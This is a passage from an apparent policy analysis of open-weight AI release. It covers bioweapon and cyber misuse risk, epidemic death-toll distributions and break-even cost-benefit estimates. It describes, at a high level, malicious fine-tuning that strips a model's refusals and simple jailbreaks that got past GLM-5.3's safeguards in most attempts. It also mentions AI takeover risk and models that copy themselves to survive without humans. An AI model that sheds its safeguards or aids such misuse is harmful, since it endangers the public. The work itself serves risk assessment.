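Openness accounts for 90% of AI's contribution in the first row and 9% in the fourth, although the model is equally dangerous in both. The formula treats the terms as independent, but they are not. Someone skilled enough to get past a closed model's safeguards is probably also better at getting past screening, and needs less help from AI.

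### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. Attackers could remove the models' refusals, so in OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it by rewarding it for completing the tasks.

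The retrained model did worse than the closed o3, which OpenAI rated below the "High" level of biological ability in its safety policy. It raised the biological ability available from open models at most slightly. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the original model.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

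The comparison with o3 is the less reassuring of the two. Attackers could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, so a slightly weaker open model could still have helped them far more. And o3 had matched the top virologists, an ability that the surveyed experts associated with a fivefold rise in risk. OpenAI and the experts evidently set different thresholds for dangerous ability.

The comparison with DeepSeek and Kimi is the right one for judging marginal risk, and on this evidence OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable. But models score close together near the top of a test, where small differences in score can hide larger differences in ability. The test was also written, and the laboratory trial that summer showed that such tests are poor predictors of what novices can do.

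### The rising baseline

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025. A year later, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, which is much more capable than those earlier models. The releases in between had raised the level of danger that Reflection could assume already existed.

Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk. Ten releases that each add exactly that much would all pass, and together they would raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.8%. At 100,000 or more deaths per epidemic, each release would add at least 50 expected deaths a year, and all ten would add at least 500.

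Hacking tests show how fast the baseline can move. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 24% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's testing body for AI.) In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. An open model that scored 35% on ExploitBench would have been 11 points above the open baseline in June but only 3 points above it by August.

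For a single developer, the latest baseline is still the correct one. But a government or industry body is wrong to apply the same test to one release after another without adding up the results. It could instead fix a reference date, measure every later model against what was available then, and limit the total increase in risk. Zhang notes that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A fixed date would at least give different developers the same baseline.

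Published weights can also become more dangerous after their release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai says its hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Other people with enough skill and computing power could improve published weights in a similar way. Later training methods might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI's own team could in its 2025 worst-case test.

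### How far open models lag

If no similar open model exists yet, the lag between closed and open models determines how soon one will. In 2025, Casper and colleagues cited estimates of a 6 to 12 month lag in general ability. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for models released between January and September 2025. Most estimates from 2026 are shorter.

| Open model | Who measured | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
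|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's result for DeepSeek comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's GLM-5.2 rows are based on the release dates of the closed models that its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged most similar. The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI regards its long attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls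 lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

In July AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon provided a test. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model at hacking. Anthropic published its own assessment of the model on September 29.

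Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits on its own. It described Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier, as the first model able to do this. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so it benefits when customers and governments see open models as dangerous. CAISI has no such commercial interest, and its finding supports Anthropic's on the narrower point that GLM-5.3 led the open models.

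An open model can have the same kind of ability as a closed one and still be less capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, which is the best result Irregular has found so far for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. Barry's 6 to 7 months is probably a better estimate of the overall lag than Anthropic's five, because it is based on an index of many results instead of when one ability first appeared.

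The table includes no biology measurements, so the gpt-oss scores are the closest available indication of the lag in that field. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, and by August several open models were scoring about as well as OpenAI's closed model on laboratory troubleshooting. That suggests a lag of four months or less, although the gap may be larger than it looks because the scores are crowded near the top. The lag matters because closed developers are unsure how dangerous their own models are. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. With a six-month lag, an open model of similar general ability would be on the internet by August 2026.

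If a developer released the weights six months before anyone else would, the added risk in the first row of the earlier table would last only those six months. At 0.86 percentage points a year, the release would add a total of 0.43 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic.

Defenders can also do more with six months against some threats than others. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A company can repair software within weeks, but developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment usually takes much longer, so the same lag probably gives less protection against an epidemic.

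### How well closed safeguards hold

The lag figures understate what an ordinary attacker gains from an open model. When UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models alongside Kimi K3, they switched off the safeguards used in the public versions to measure the models' full ability. An attacker who cannot get past those safeguards cannot use that full ability, so an open model half a year behind may be the most helpful one available to them.

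People sometimes talk a closed model past its refusals, misuse goes unnoticed, and thieves could steal the weights. How much protection a closed model offers depends on how often and how badly its safeguards fail. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same techniques never worked on the protected Claude models. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private and relied on those safeguards alone, they would have stopped at most 36% of attempts by Anthropic's measure, removing only a modest part of the danger. A closed service with safeguards like Claude's would have removed much more.

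Both results concern hacking requests, and neither rate measures the share of attackers that a closed service would stop. Attackers can try again after a refusal, so safeguards are weaker than the rate per attempt implies. But someone planning an epidemic would need help many times over weeks or months, and each request gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. To compare the two effects, researchers would need to test whether skilled people can complete a long project through a monitored service that can ban them, not just whether they can trick a model once.

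Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had also added defences to GLM-5.3, including systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had argued that small security teams and open-source developers deserved access to advanced tools. Fasano and colleagues themselves accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can make an open model less dangerous before releasing it by removing hazardous biology from its training data. Because the model never learns this material, removing its refusals does not expose it. In the formula, successful filtering reduces the help the new model adds beyond existing ones, possibly to zero.

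The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. In one of them, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. But Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that details of the method explain the difference, and they say developers publish too little about their filters to allow a proper comparison. So far, removing whole fields of science has worked better than removing narrow topics.

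That last finding also means that filtering reduces a model's benefits. A model that has learned no virology is little use to a vaccine researcher, and the O'Brien team's filter also discarded many harmless documents. A developer could publish a filtered model for general use and offer an unfiltered one to vetted biologists through a closed service. This would keep most of the savings in B, since few customers use AI for virology, but researchers who need the weights of a model that knows biology would lose out.

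The protection from filtering may not last either. Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo any of its safeguards with enough further training on enough data, so Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make this laborious. That still helps against a lone novice, who is less able than a trained team to retrain a model. A filter that worked on a small model in 2025 may also be too loose for a large one now, because larger models learn more from each example and can piece together facts that no single document states.

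### Screening DNA orders

Mandatory screening works at a later stage and does not depend on which model an attacker used. If it stopped 70% of attacks, it would cut the added risk from open weights by 70%, and it would also cut the risk from closed models and from people working without AI. It would preserve almost all of the savings, research and independence that open models provide. A government that cares about both the benefits and the risks should therefore pursue screening first, whatever it decides about weights.

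How much a government can then relax about open models depends on how completely screening works. The survey's participants assumed a legal requirement in all major economies, and one with gaps would stop fewer people. Their forecast of 0.4% also assumed closed weights and jailbreak safeguards. A forecast for screening with open models still available would be more useful to a government that has decided against restricting them, and the institute could get one by asking the same experts one more question.

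## How rare, very large epidemics drive the average

Every estimate of expected deaths depends on how many people an epidemic would kill if one began. Righetti used an average of about 2.5 million, while the Forecasting Research Institute's survey set only a minimum of 100,000. The average is hard to estimate because epidemics have no typical size. Most recorded epidemics killed thousands or tens of thousands of people, but a few killed tens of millions.

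### The Pareto distribution

Outbreaks grow by multiplying, so a little more growth can mean a much higher death toll. In a simple model, every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, and the toll then has a 50% chance of doubling, another 50% chance of doubling again, and so on until it stops. Each doubling is half as likely as the one before but adds twice as many deaths, so each adds the same amount to the average. With no limit on the number of doublings, the average is infinite. If the chance of doubling is below 50%, each doubling adds less than the one before and the average is finite, while above 50% each adds more.

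The Pareto distribution describes this pattern as a smooth curve:

chance that an epidemic kills more than x people = (L ÷ x)^α

L is the smallest death toll that counts as an epidemic, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger death tolls become less likely. A lower α means a heavier tail. If an epidemic that reaches a given death toll has a 50% chance of reaching twice that toll, α is 1. If the chance is 71%, α is 0.5. When α is above 1, the average death toll is αL ÷ (α − 1), which is 30,000 when α is 1.5 and L is 10,000. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something caps the death toll.

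The number of people alive is one such cap, but the average then depends heavily on the size of the cap. With an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of L = 10,000 deaths, both chosen only for illustration, a cap of H deaths gives an average equal to the square root of L × H. Raising the cap from 100 million to 8 billion raises the average from 1 million deaths to 8.9 million, while the median, which half of all epidemics exceed, stays just under 40,000.

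The table divides up the epidemics under the 8 billion cap.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Share of epidemics | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 68.5% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.7% | 24.2% |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 0.2% | 64.7% |

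In this distribution, only 0.9% of epidemics kill more than 100 million people, but they account for 89% of expected deaths. A historian with records of 72 epidemics from it would have a 53% chance of finding none that large, and would probably greatly underestimate the average death toll.

### The historical record

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Three epidemics, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu, account for about three-quarters of all the deaths. Estimates of the Black Death's toll range from 75 million to 200 million, and using the high estimate instead of the low one raises the average for all 72 epidemics by 1.7 million.

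Cirillo and Taleb measured the tail by rescaling death tolls so that the world's population became infinity and smaller tolls barely changed. They fitted a Pareto-type curve to epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, then converted the result back to the original scale. The exponent was about 0.62, low enough that the average would be infinite if the world's population didn't limit the number of deaths. With that limit, the average was 7 million deaths, about 40% higher than the simple average of the records. The exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly varied every death toll by up to 20%. But only 25 epidemics were large enough to use, and given the standard error, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7.

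The average also depends on whether we count deaths or the share of the population killed. The Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, which would be 2.7 billion today. Scaling every epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's table to today's population raises the simple average from 4.9 million deaths to about 85 million, and two medieval plagues account for four-fifths of the higher figure. That figure is too high as a guide to the present, because medieval societies had no antibiotics or vaccines and did not know what caused the disease.

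Corral (2020) disputed the claim of an infinite average in *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”*. A lognormal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed but always has a finite average, fitted the same 72 epidemics about as well. Corral also generated 72 artificial epidemics from a lognormal and found the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. When Corral left out more of the smaller epidemics, the Pareto exponent kept rising, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal.

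Corral is right that the data cannot show which curve is correct, but the lognormal also gives a large average. Corral's fitted values imply an average of about 25 million deaths, more than half of which comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Excluding those impossible cases leaves an average of about 11 million, more than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million.

A larger dataset points to a similarly heavy tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with full figures for 182. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and found a tail exponent of 0.71. This exponent doesn't apply directly to total deaths, because a mild epidemic lasting decades can kill more people than an intense one lasting a year.

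In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated from such a tail and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur on average at least once every 12,000 years. That possibility alone would contribute more than 300,000 expected deaths a year. However, the records behind the estimate cover only about 350 years and include no epidemic close to that size.

Righetti compared several sources when choosing a death toll for the bioterrorism model. Leaving aside one study of 20th-century flu pandemics, which averaged about 20 million deaths, most sources implied averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that killed more than 100 million people lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

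Righetti's own estimate lies within the first range but has a much thinner tail. It is a lognormal distribution in which 90% of epidemics kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. Under this distribution, only about one epidemic in 2,000 kills more than 100 million people, and these account for about 3% of expected deaths, compared with 89% in the Pareto example. The $100 billion headline figure therefore includes almost nothing for the largest catastrophes.

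### From natural epidemics to deliberate ones

All these figures describe natural epidemics. Righetti considers them a suitable guide to deliberate ones and mentions two differences that have opposite effects. Attackers might choose a virus because it is easy to make, even if others are deadlier. But they would also be trying to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely.

The forecasters Righetti surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data suggest. Righetti suggests that a virus that deadly may be much harder to design on purpose. This is a good reason to use a thinner tail for lone attackers with known viruses, but a weaker reason to use one for a future in which AI helps people find new viruses.

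Modern medicine also makes the old data a poor guide to future epidemics. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, which removed everything after 1945. Their curve therefore shows how bad epidemics get when medicine does little to stop them. They also cite modelling in which COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without measures such as quarantine. The same measures would slow a deliberate epidemic, though nobody knows how well they would work against a much deadlier disease.

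The record of natural epidemics is most useful for the middle of the distribution, where there are dozens of cases. It has only one epidemic with more than 100 million deaths, or two or three if the highest death toll estimates are right, and all of them came before modern medicine. Analysts therefore have to estimate that part of the curve largely by judgement.

### Medians and averages

Rare, extreme outcomes may have no effect on a median. Most houses do not burn down in a given year, so the median fire loss is zero, but an insurer that charged nothing would soon go bankrupt paying for the few that do.

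Righetti's headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year have this weakness because they are medians of simulated results. (The boxes in the report's summary chart mark the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and a later chart shows a median of about 2,000.) Each result is the expected number of deaths a year under one possible set of input values, not the number of people who die in a particular year, which would have a median of zero. A decision-maker who does not know which set is right needs the average of all the results.

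The rough averages given earlier for Righetti's results assume a lognormal distribution, in which the average is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top and bottom of a 90% interval, divided by 3.29. Righetti's interval without AI runs from 146 to 35,000, so σ is about 1.67 and the average is four times the median. The averages in the table were calculated this way for this report and were not published by Righetti or the reviewers.

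| Source of the estimates | Without AI: median | Without AI: average | With AI: median | With AI: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 58,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 2,000 | 14,000 | 8,000 | 45,000 |
| The six experts among them | 5,000 | 122,000 | 7,000 | 67,000 |

By this method, AI adds about 31,000 expected deaths a year on the reviewers' figures, compared with about 50,000 on Righetti's.

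The last row shows how fragile the method is. Taken literally, it means that AI would nearly halve expected deaths, which no expert claimed. The experts' interval without AI is extremely wide, from 58 to 237,000, and fitting a lognormal curve to such a wide interval gives a very high average. Each end of the interval is also the median of six people's answers, so the interval does not describe any one expert's beliefs. Righetti's intervals suit the method better because they come from a single simulation, but they do not fit a lognormal perfectly either. With AI, the upper end is further from the median than it would be on a lognormal curve, so the estimate of 58,000 may be too low.

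Multiplying the values in Righetti's table gave only about 4,000 deaths a year without AI, partly because it used a middle value for the share of people who would attempt an attack. If the range for that share is lognormal, the average share is 2.7 times the middle value.

Righetti could settle the matter by publishing the average of the 100,000 simulated results. Until then, 50,000 is less precise than 12,000 but a better estimate of what the model implies for a cost-benefit calculation.

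### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails can raise an average and, in some cases, also make the outcome of a cost-benefit analysis depend almost entirely on an arbitrary choice. He called this result the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument has five steps.

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. With a commonly used level of risk aversion, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.
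2. Future consumption is uncertain, and a catastrophe could reduce it to almost nothing. Weitzman asks how much people would give up today to guarantee themselves one extra unit of consumption in that future.
3. If the growth of consumption follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, the answer is finite. Terrible outcomes become less likely faster than the value of an extra dollar rises.
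4. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of past observations. Averaging over all the spreads that could have produced those observations gives a curve with a heavier tail.
5. In that tail, the probability of a disaster falls fairly slowly as its scale increases, while the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially. The product of the two grows without limit, so people would give up an unlimited amount today. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number of them removes the problem.

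Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was useless, so he set a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much a society would pay to avoid its own destruction, which he compares to the value of a statistical life. Under his theorem, as this value rises without limit, so does the amount people would give up today. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

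Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If avoiding the end of civilisation is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, Weitzman calculates that people would pay 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If it is worth 100 times annual consumption, the same formula gives 33%. Both answers are finite, but they would lead to very different policies.

Weitzman named pandemics and biotechnology among about half a dozen other possible catastrophes to which the theorem might apply. He thought biotechnology was much less worrying than climate change, reasoning that genetically modified crops were unlikely to outcompete wild plants because nature had already tested countless mutations. That argument has little bearing on the risk of someone deliberately starting an epidemic.

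### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that it applied widely. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he proposed a practical test. A city deciding how far from a fault line to allow building could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the right distance soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes hardly matter to the decision. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls the problem "weak tail dominance." Under "strong tail dominance," which the theorem requires, the distance keeps growing and there is no best policy.

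Strong dominance requires both that the probability of disaster fall slowly enough as its severity increases and that the harm become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus showed that a heavy tail is not enough, since a simple model with Pareto-distributed losses can still have a finite expected value when people are only moderately averse to risk. He also thought infinite harm was unrealistic, because it would mean spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth, and no society behaves like that. He preferred to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. He also checked two historical databases of economic disasters and found that their tails were not heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

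Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. An analyst who replaces infinity with a large finite number still has to choose that number. Weitzman later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman, 2011). Nordhaus agreed that tail events are sometimes extremely important. The remaining disagreement is about how often they determine the result.

Nordhaus has a stronger argument than Weitzman on whether the expected loss from deaths in an epidemic can be infinite. The net-value formula assigns every death the same dollar amount, and deaths cannot exceed the population, so the expected loss is finite. An analyst could bring Weitzman's problem back by treating the end of civilisation as worse than the sum of the deaths, because that extra loss has no obvious limit.

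Nordhaus also pointed out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. A tail matters to a decision only if the decision would change that tail. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect which policy we choose. For open-weight models, the relevant death toll is therefore the average for the attacks that a release would add. If a release made epidemics with a million deaths more likely but left the chance of epidemics with a billion deaths unchanged, the larger epidemics would not affect the comparison between releasing the model and withholding it.

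If the added attacks followed the Pareto example, they would fail Nordhaus's test until almost the last step. Epidemics of up to 10 million deaths contribute 0.3 million deaths to the average. The contribution rises to 1 million if the limit is 100 million, 3.2 million if it is 1 billion, and the full 8.9 million if it is 8 billion. An analyst who assumes a tail this heavy should publish the result for several limits, so readers can see how much of it comes from epidemics larger than any on record.

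## Comparing the benefits with the expected deaths

Few people have publicly quantified both the benefits and the expected deaths. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, did so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, published in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had it.

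Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range he thought reasonable after allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. That puts the cost of the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match it, openness would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would as closed services, and he doubts that it does. These percentages fit world output, roughly $100 trillion a year. The same costs would be about 0.3% to 3% of American GDP.

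Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths does not follow directly from his inputs. He models the pandemics in question on COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, and he thinks open weights would raise their probability by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000. Reaching 100,000 requires either a probability increase of 0.33% or an average of 100 million deaths per pandemic. He may have the higher average in mind, since he also says that much of the risk comes from a heavy tail. If 30 million is the smallest death toll he is counting and larger ones follow a Pareto distribution, an exponent of about 1.4 gives an average of 100 million. That tail is thinner than those that Cirillo and Taleb or Marani and colleagues found in historical epidemics. If 30 million is the average instead, the cost falls to between $30 billion and $300 billion.

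Greenblatt's figure is about twice the average of roughly 50,000 added deaths implied by Righetti's simulation, and eight times the 12,000 that Righetti published. In a comment on the essay, Vasco Grilo compared Greenblatt's figure with deaths from natural epidemics. Since 1900, epidemics have killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year, equivalent to 2.36 million people in 2025, so open models would add about 4%. Grilo did not know whether that was too high or too low. Even a small percentage increase in so many deaths can outweigh the benefits of a release.

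Despite the expected deaths, Greenblatt thinks releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because it could reduce the risk of people losing control of much more powerful AI later, which worries him more. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their internals, which helps safety research, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people, so a release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. He still does not advocate release, because it would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He also thinks open weights would be less beneficial if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, and he expects releases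 to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

One part in 16,000 is far too small to measure, so the argument depends on whether open weights help safety research at all. A reader of *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* on the forum LessWrong objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, such as DeepSeek R1, and mostly worked with versions small enough to run cheaply. If so, developers could keep most of the benefit by publishing small models, which become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt replied that people did use models with 70 billion parameters, which could come close to the frontier, but agreed that the value of further releases was quite uncertain.

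### The break-even probability

Someone who does not trust any estimate of Δp, the added annual probability of catastrophe, can ask how large it would have to be to cancel the benefits. Setting the net value to zero and rearranging gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = annual benefits ÷ (deaths if it happens × value per death)

or, in symbols,

Δp* = B ÷ (D × v)

If a release raises the annual probability by more than Δp*, its expected harm exceeds its benefits. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths and $8.75 million per death, one epidemic costs about $21.9 trillion.

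| Annual benefits | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent to one extra epidemic every | Expected deaths offset per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.005% | 22,000 years | 110 |
| $25 billion | 0.11% | 875 years | 2,900 |
| $250 billion | 1.1% | 88 years | 29,000 |

The first row is close to the top of Nagle and Yue's range for what users would have lost without open models in 2025, and the second is close to their estimate of potential savings. The third, which nobody has derived from data, represents the view that the unmeasured benefits of open models are many times larger than the measured ones.

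In Righetti's scenario, AI that coaches novices raises the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points. If open weights caused the whole rise, the expected harm would be $197 billion a year. That is far more than the benefits in the first two rows and somewhat less than those in the third.

Nagle and Yue's savings come from all open models, while the 0.9 points come only from models good enough to coach a novice. The right value of B could therefore be well below $25 billion for a rule that restricted only those models.

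*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis of weight releases because they are irreversible. It also says that releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, a limit that applies regardless of the benefits. These positions are compatible only if such a model would exceed the break-even probability even under the largest reasonable estimate of the benefits. On Righetti's numbers, it would if that estimate is $25 billion and open weights cause most of the rise in risk, but not if the estimate is $250 billion.

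### When the largest epidemics decide

The break-even probability falls as the average death toll rises. The table below keeps benefits at $25 billion and the value per death at $8.75 million. The averages of 1 million and 8.9 million deaths come from the same illustrative Pareto distribution, with the largest possible epidemic set at 100 million deaths for the first and 8 billion for the second.

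| Average deaths per epidemic | Break-even probability | Net value if open weights cause the whole 0.9-point rise | Net value if they cause a tenth of it | Share of the rise at which benefits equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.29% | −$54 billion | +$17 billion | 32% |
| 2.5 million | 0.11% | −$172 billion | +$5 billion | 13% |
| 8.9 million | 0.03% | −$676 billion | −$45 billion | 4% |

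If open weights cause the whole rise, release has a net cost in every row, and the choice of tail changes only the size of that cost. If they cause a tenth of it, because similar open models already exist or closed safeguards work badly, release has a net benefit of $17 billion a year with the thinner tail and a net cost of $45 billion a year with the heavier one.

More generally, whether the benefits outweigh the expected deaths depends on the tail when the added probability lies between the break-even values for the lowest and highest plausible averages. With benefits of $1 billion, those values are 0.011% and 0.001%. Even a tenth of the rise exceeds both, so the expected deaths outweigh the benefits whatever the tail looks like. With benefits of $250 billion, the values are 2.9% and 0.32%. A tenth of the rise is below both, so the benefits outweigh the expected deaths, but the whole rise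 falls between them, so the result depends on the tail.

The 0.9-point rise is the difference between two medians, but a decision-maker needs the difference between averages, for the same reason as with deaths. If the simulated probabilities are roughly lognormal, Righetti's published intervals imply average annual chances of about 0.3% without AI and 2.6% with it, a rise of about 2.3 points. A tenth of that is 0.23 points, which exceeds the break-even probability if the average death toll is 2.5 million, but not if it is 1 million. The result still depends on how likely very large death tolls are, but the expected harm from release now exceeds the benefits at Righetti's own average death toll.

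The closest precedent for this calculation is *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), which compared the gains in health and income from faster science with the danger that it would help people engineer deadly viruses. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, the paper found that faster science remained worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15% of the population a year. That is around 12 million deaths a year today, over 4,000 times as many as $25 billion of benefits would offset. The benefits of open-weight models measured so far would therefore outweigh far fewer deaths than the benefits of faster science would.

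Clancy's result changes once the calculation includes the end of civilisation. The forecasts Clancy used came from a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated long-run risks to humanity. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts implied 20 times as many deaths a year from the new dangers as the superforecasters' did, and 140 times the annual risk of extinction. In one version of the model, faster science is harmful on the experts' figures if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while on the superforecasters' figures the future would have to be worth vastly more than that.

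Forecasts from the same tournament suggest that Righetti's model may understate the chance of the deadliest epidemics. Participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, now about 82 million people, within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, or roughly 0.06% a year between those dates. The experts' medians, 1.22% and 8%, imply about 0.34% a year. If Righetti's death tolls follow a lognormal distribution, the annual chance of an epidemic that large is below 0.001%, even with AI. Much of the gap probably arises because the tournament question covered governments, laboratory accidents and decades of new technology, while Righetti modelled lone attackers using known viruses.

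### The value placed on each death

Besides the largest epidemics, the value assigned to a death can change the verdict. Righetti's appendix lists several defensible values, and the break-even probability is inversely proportional to the one chosen. The table uses $25 billion of benefits and 2.5 million deaths.

| Value per death | Basis | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | Scaled to incomes around the world | 0.77% |
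| $1.5 million | Four times average world consumption for each of 30 lost years | 0.67% |
| $3 million | $100,000 for each of 30 lost years | 0.33% |
| $8.75 million | US government guidance, adjusted for inflation | 0.11% |
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation | 0.07% |

The highest value is about 11 times the lowest, a slightly larger ratio than that between the two average death tolls in the Pareto example. Righetti marks $3 million as the preferred figure in the appendix but uses $8.75 million for the headline result. At $3 million each, the 12,000 added deaths would cost $36 billion a year instead of about $100 billion.

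An American value per death is hard to defend for an epidemic that would kill people everywhere. The 0.9-point rise adds 22,500 expected deaths a year, or a risk of about 2.7 in a million for each person on Earth. Valuing each death at $8.75 million assumes that everyone would be willing to pay about $24 a year to avoid that risk. An American might well pay that, but in the poorest group of countries, where output per person is $920 a year, it is 2.6% of the average income, and few people could spare that much for such a small reduction in risk.

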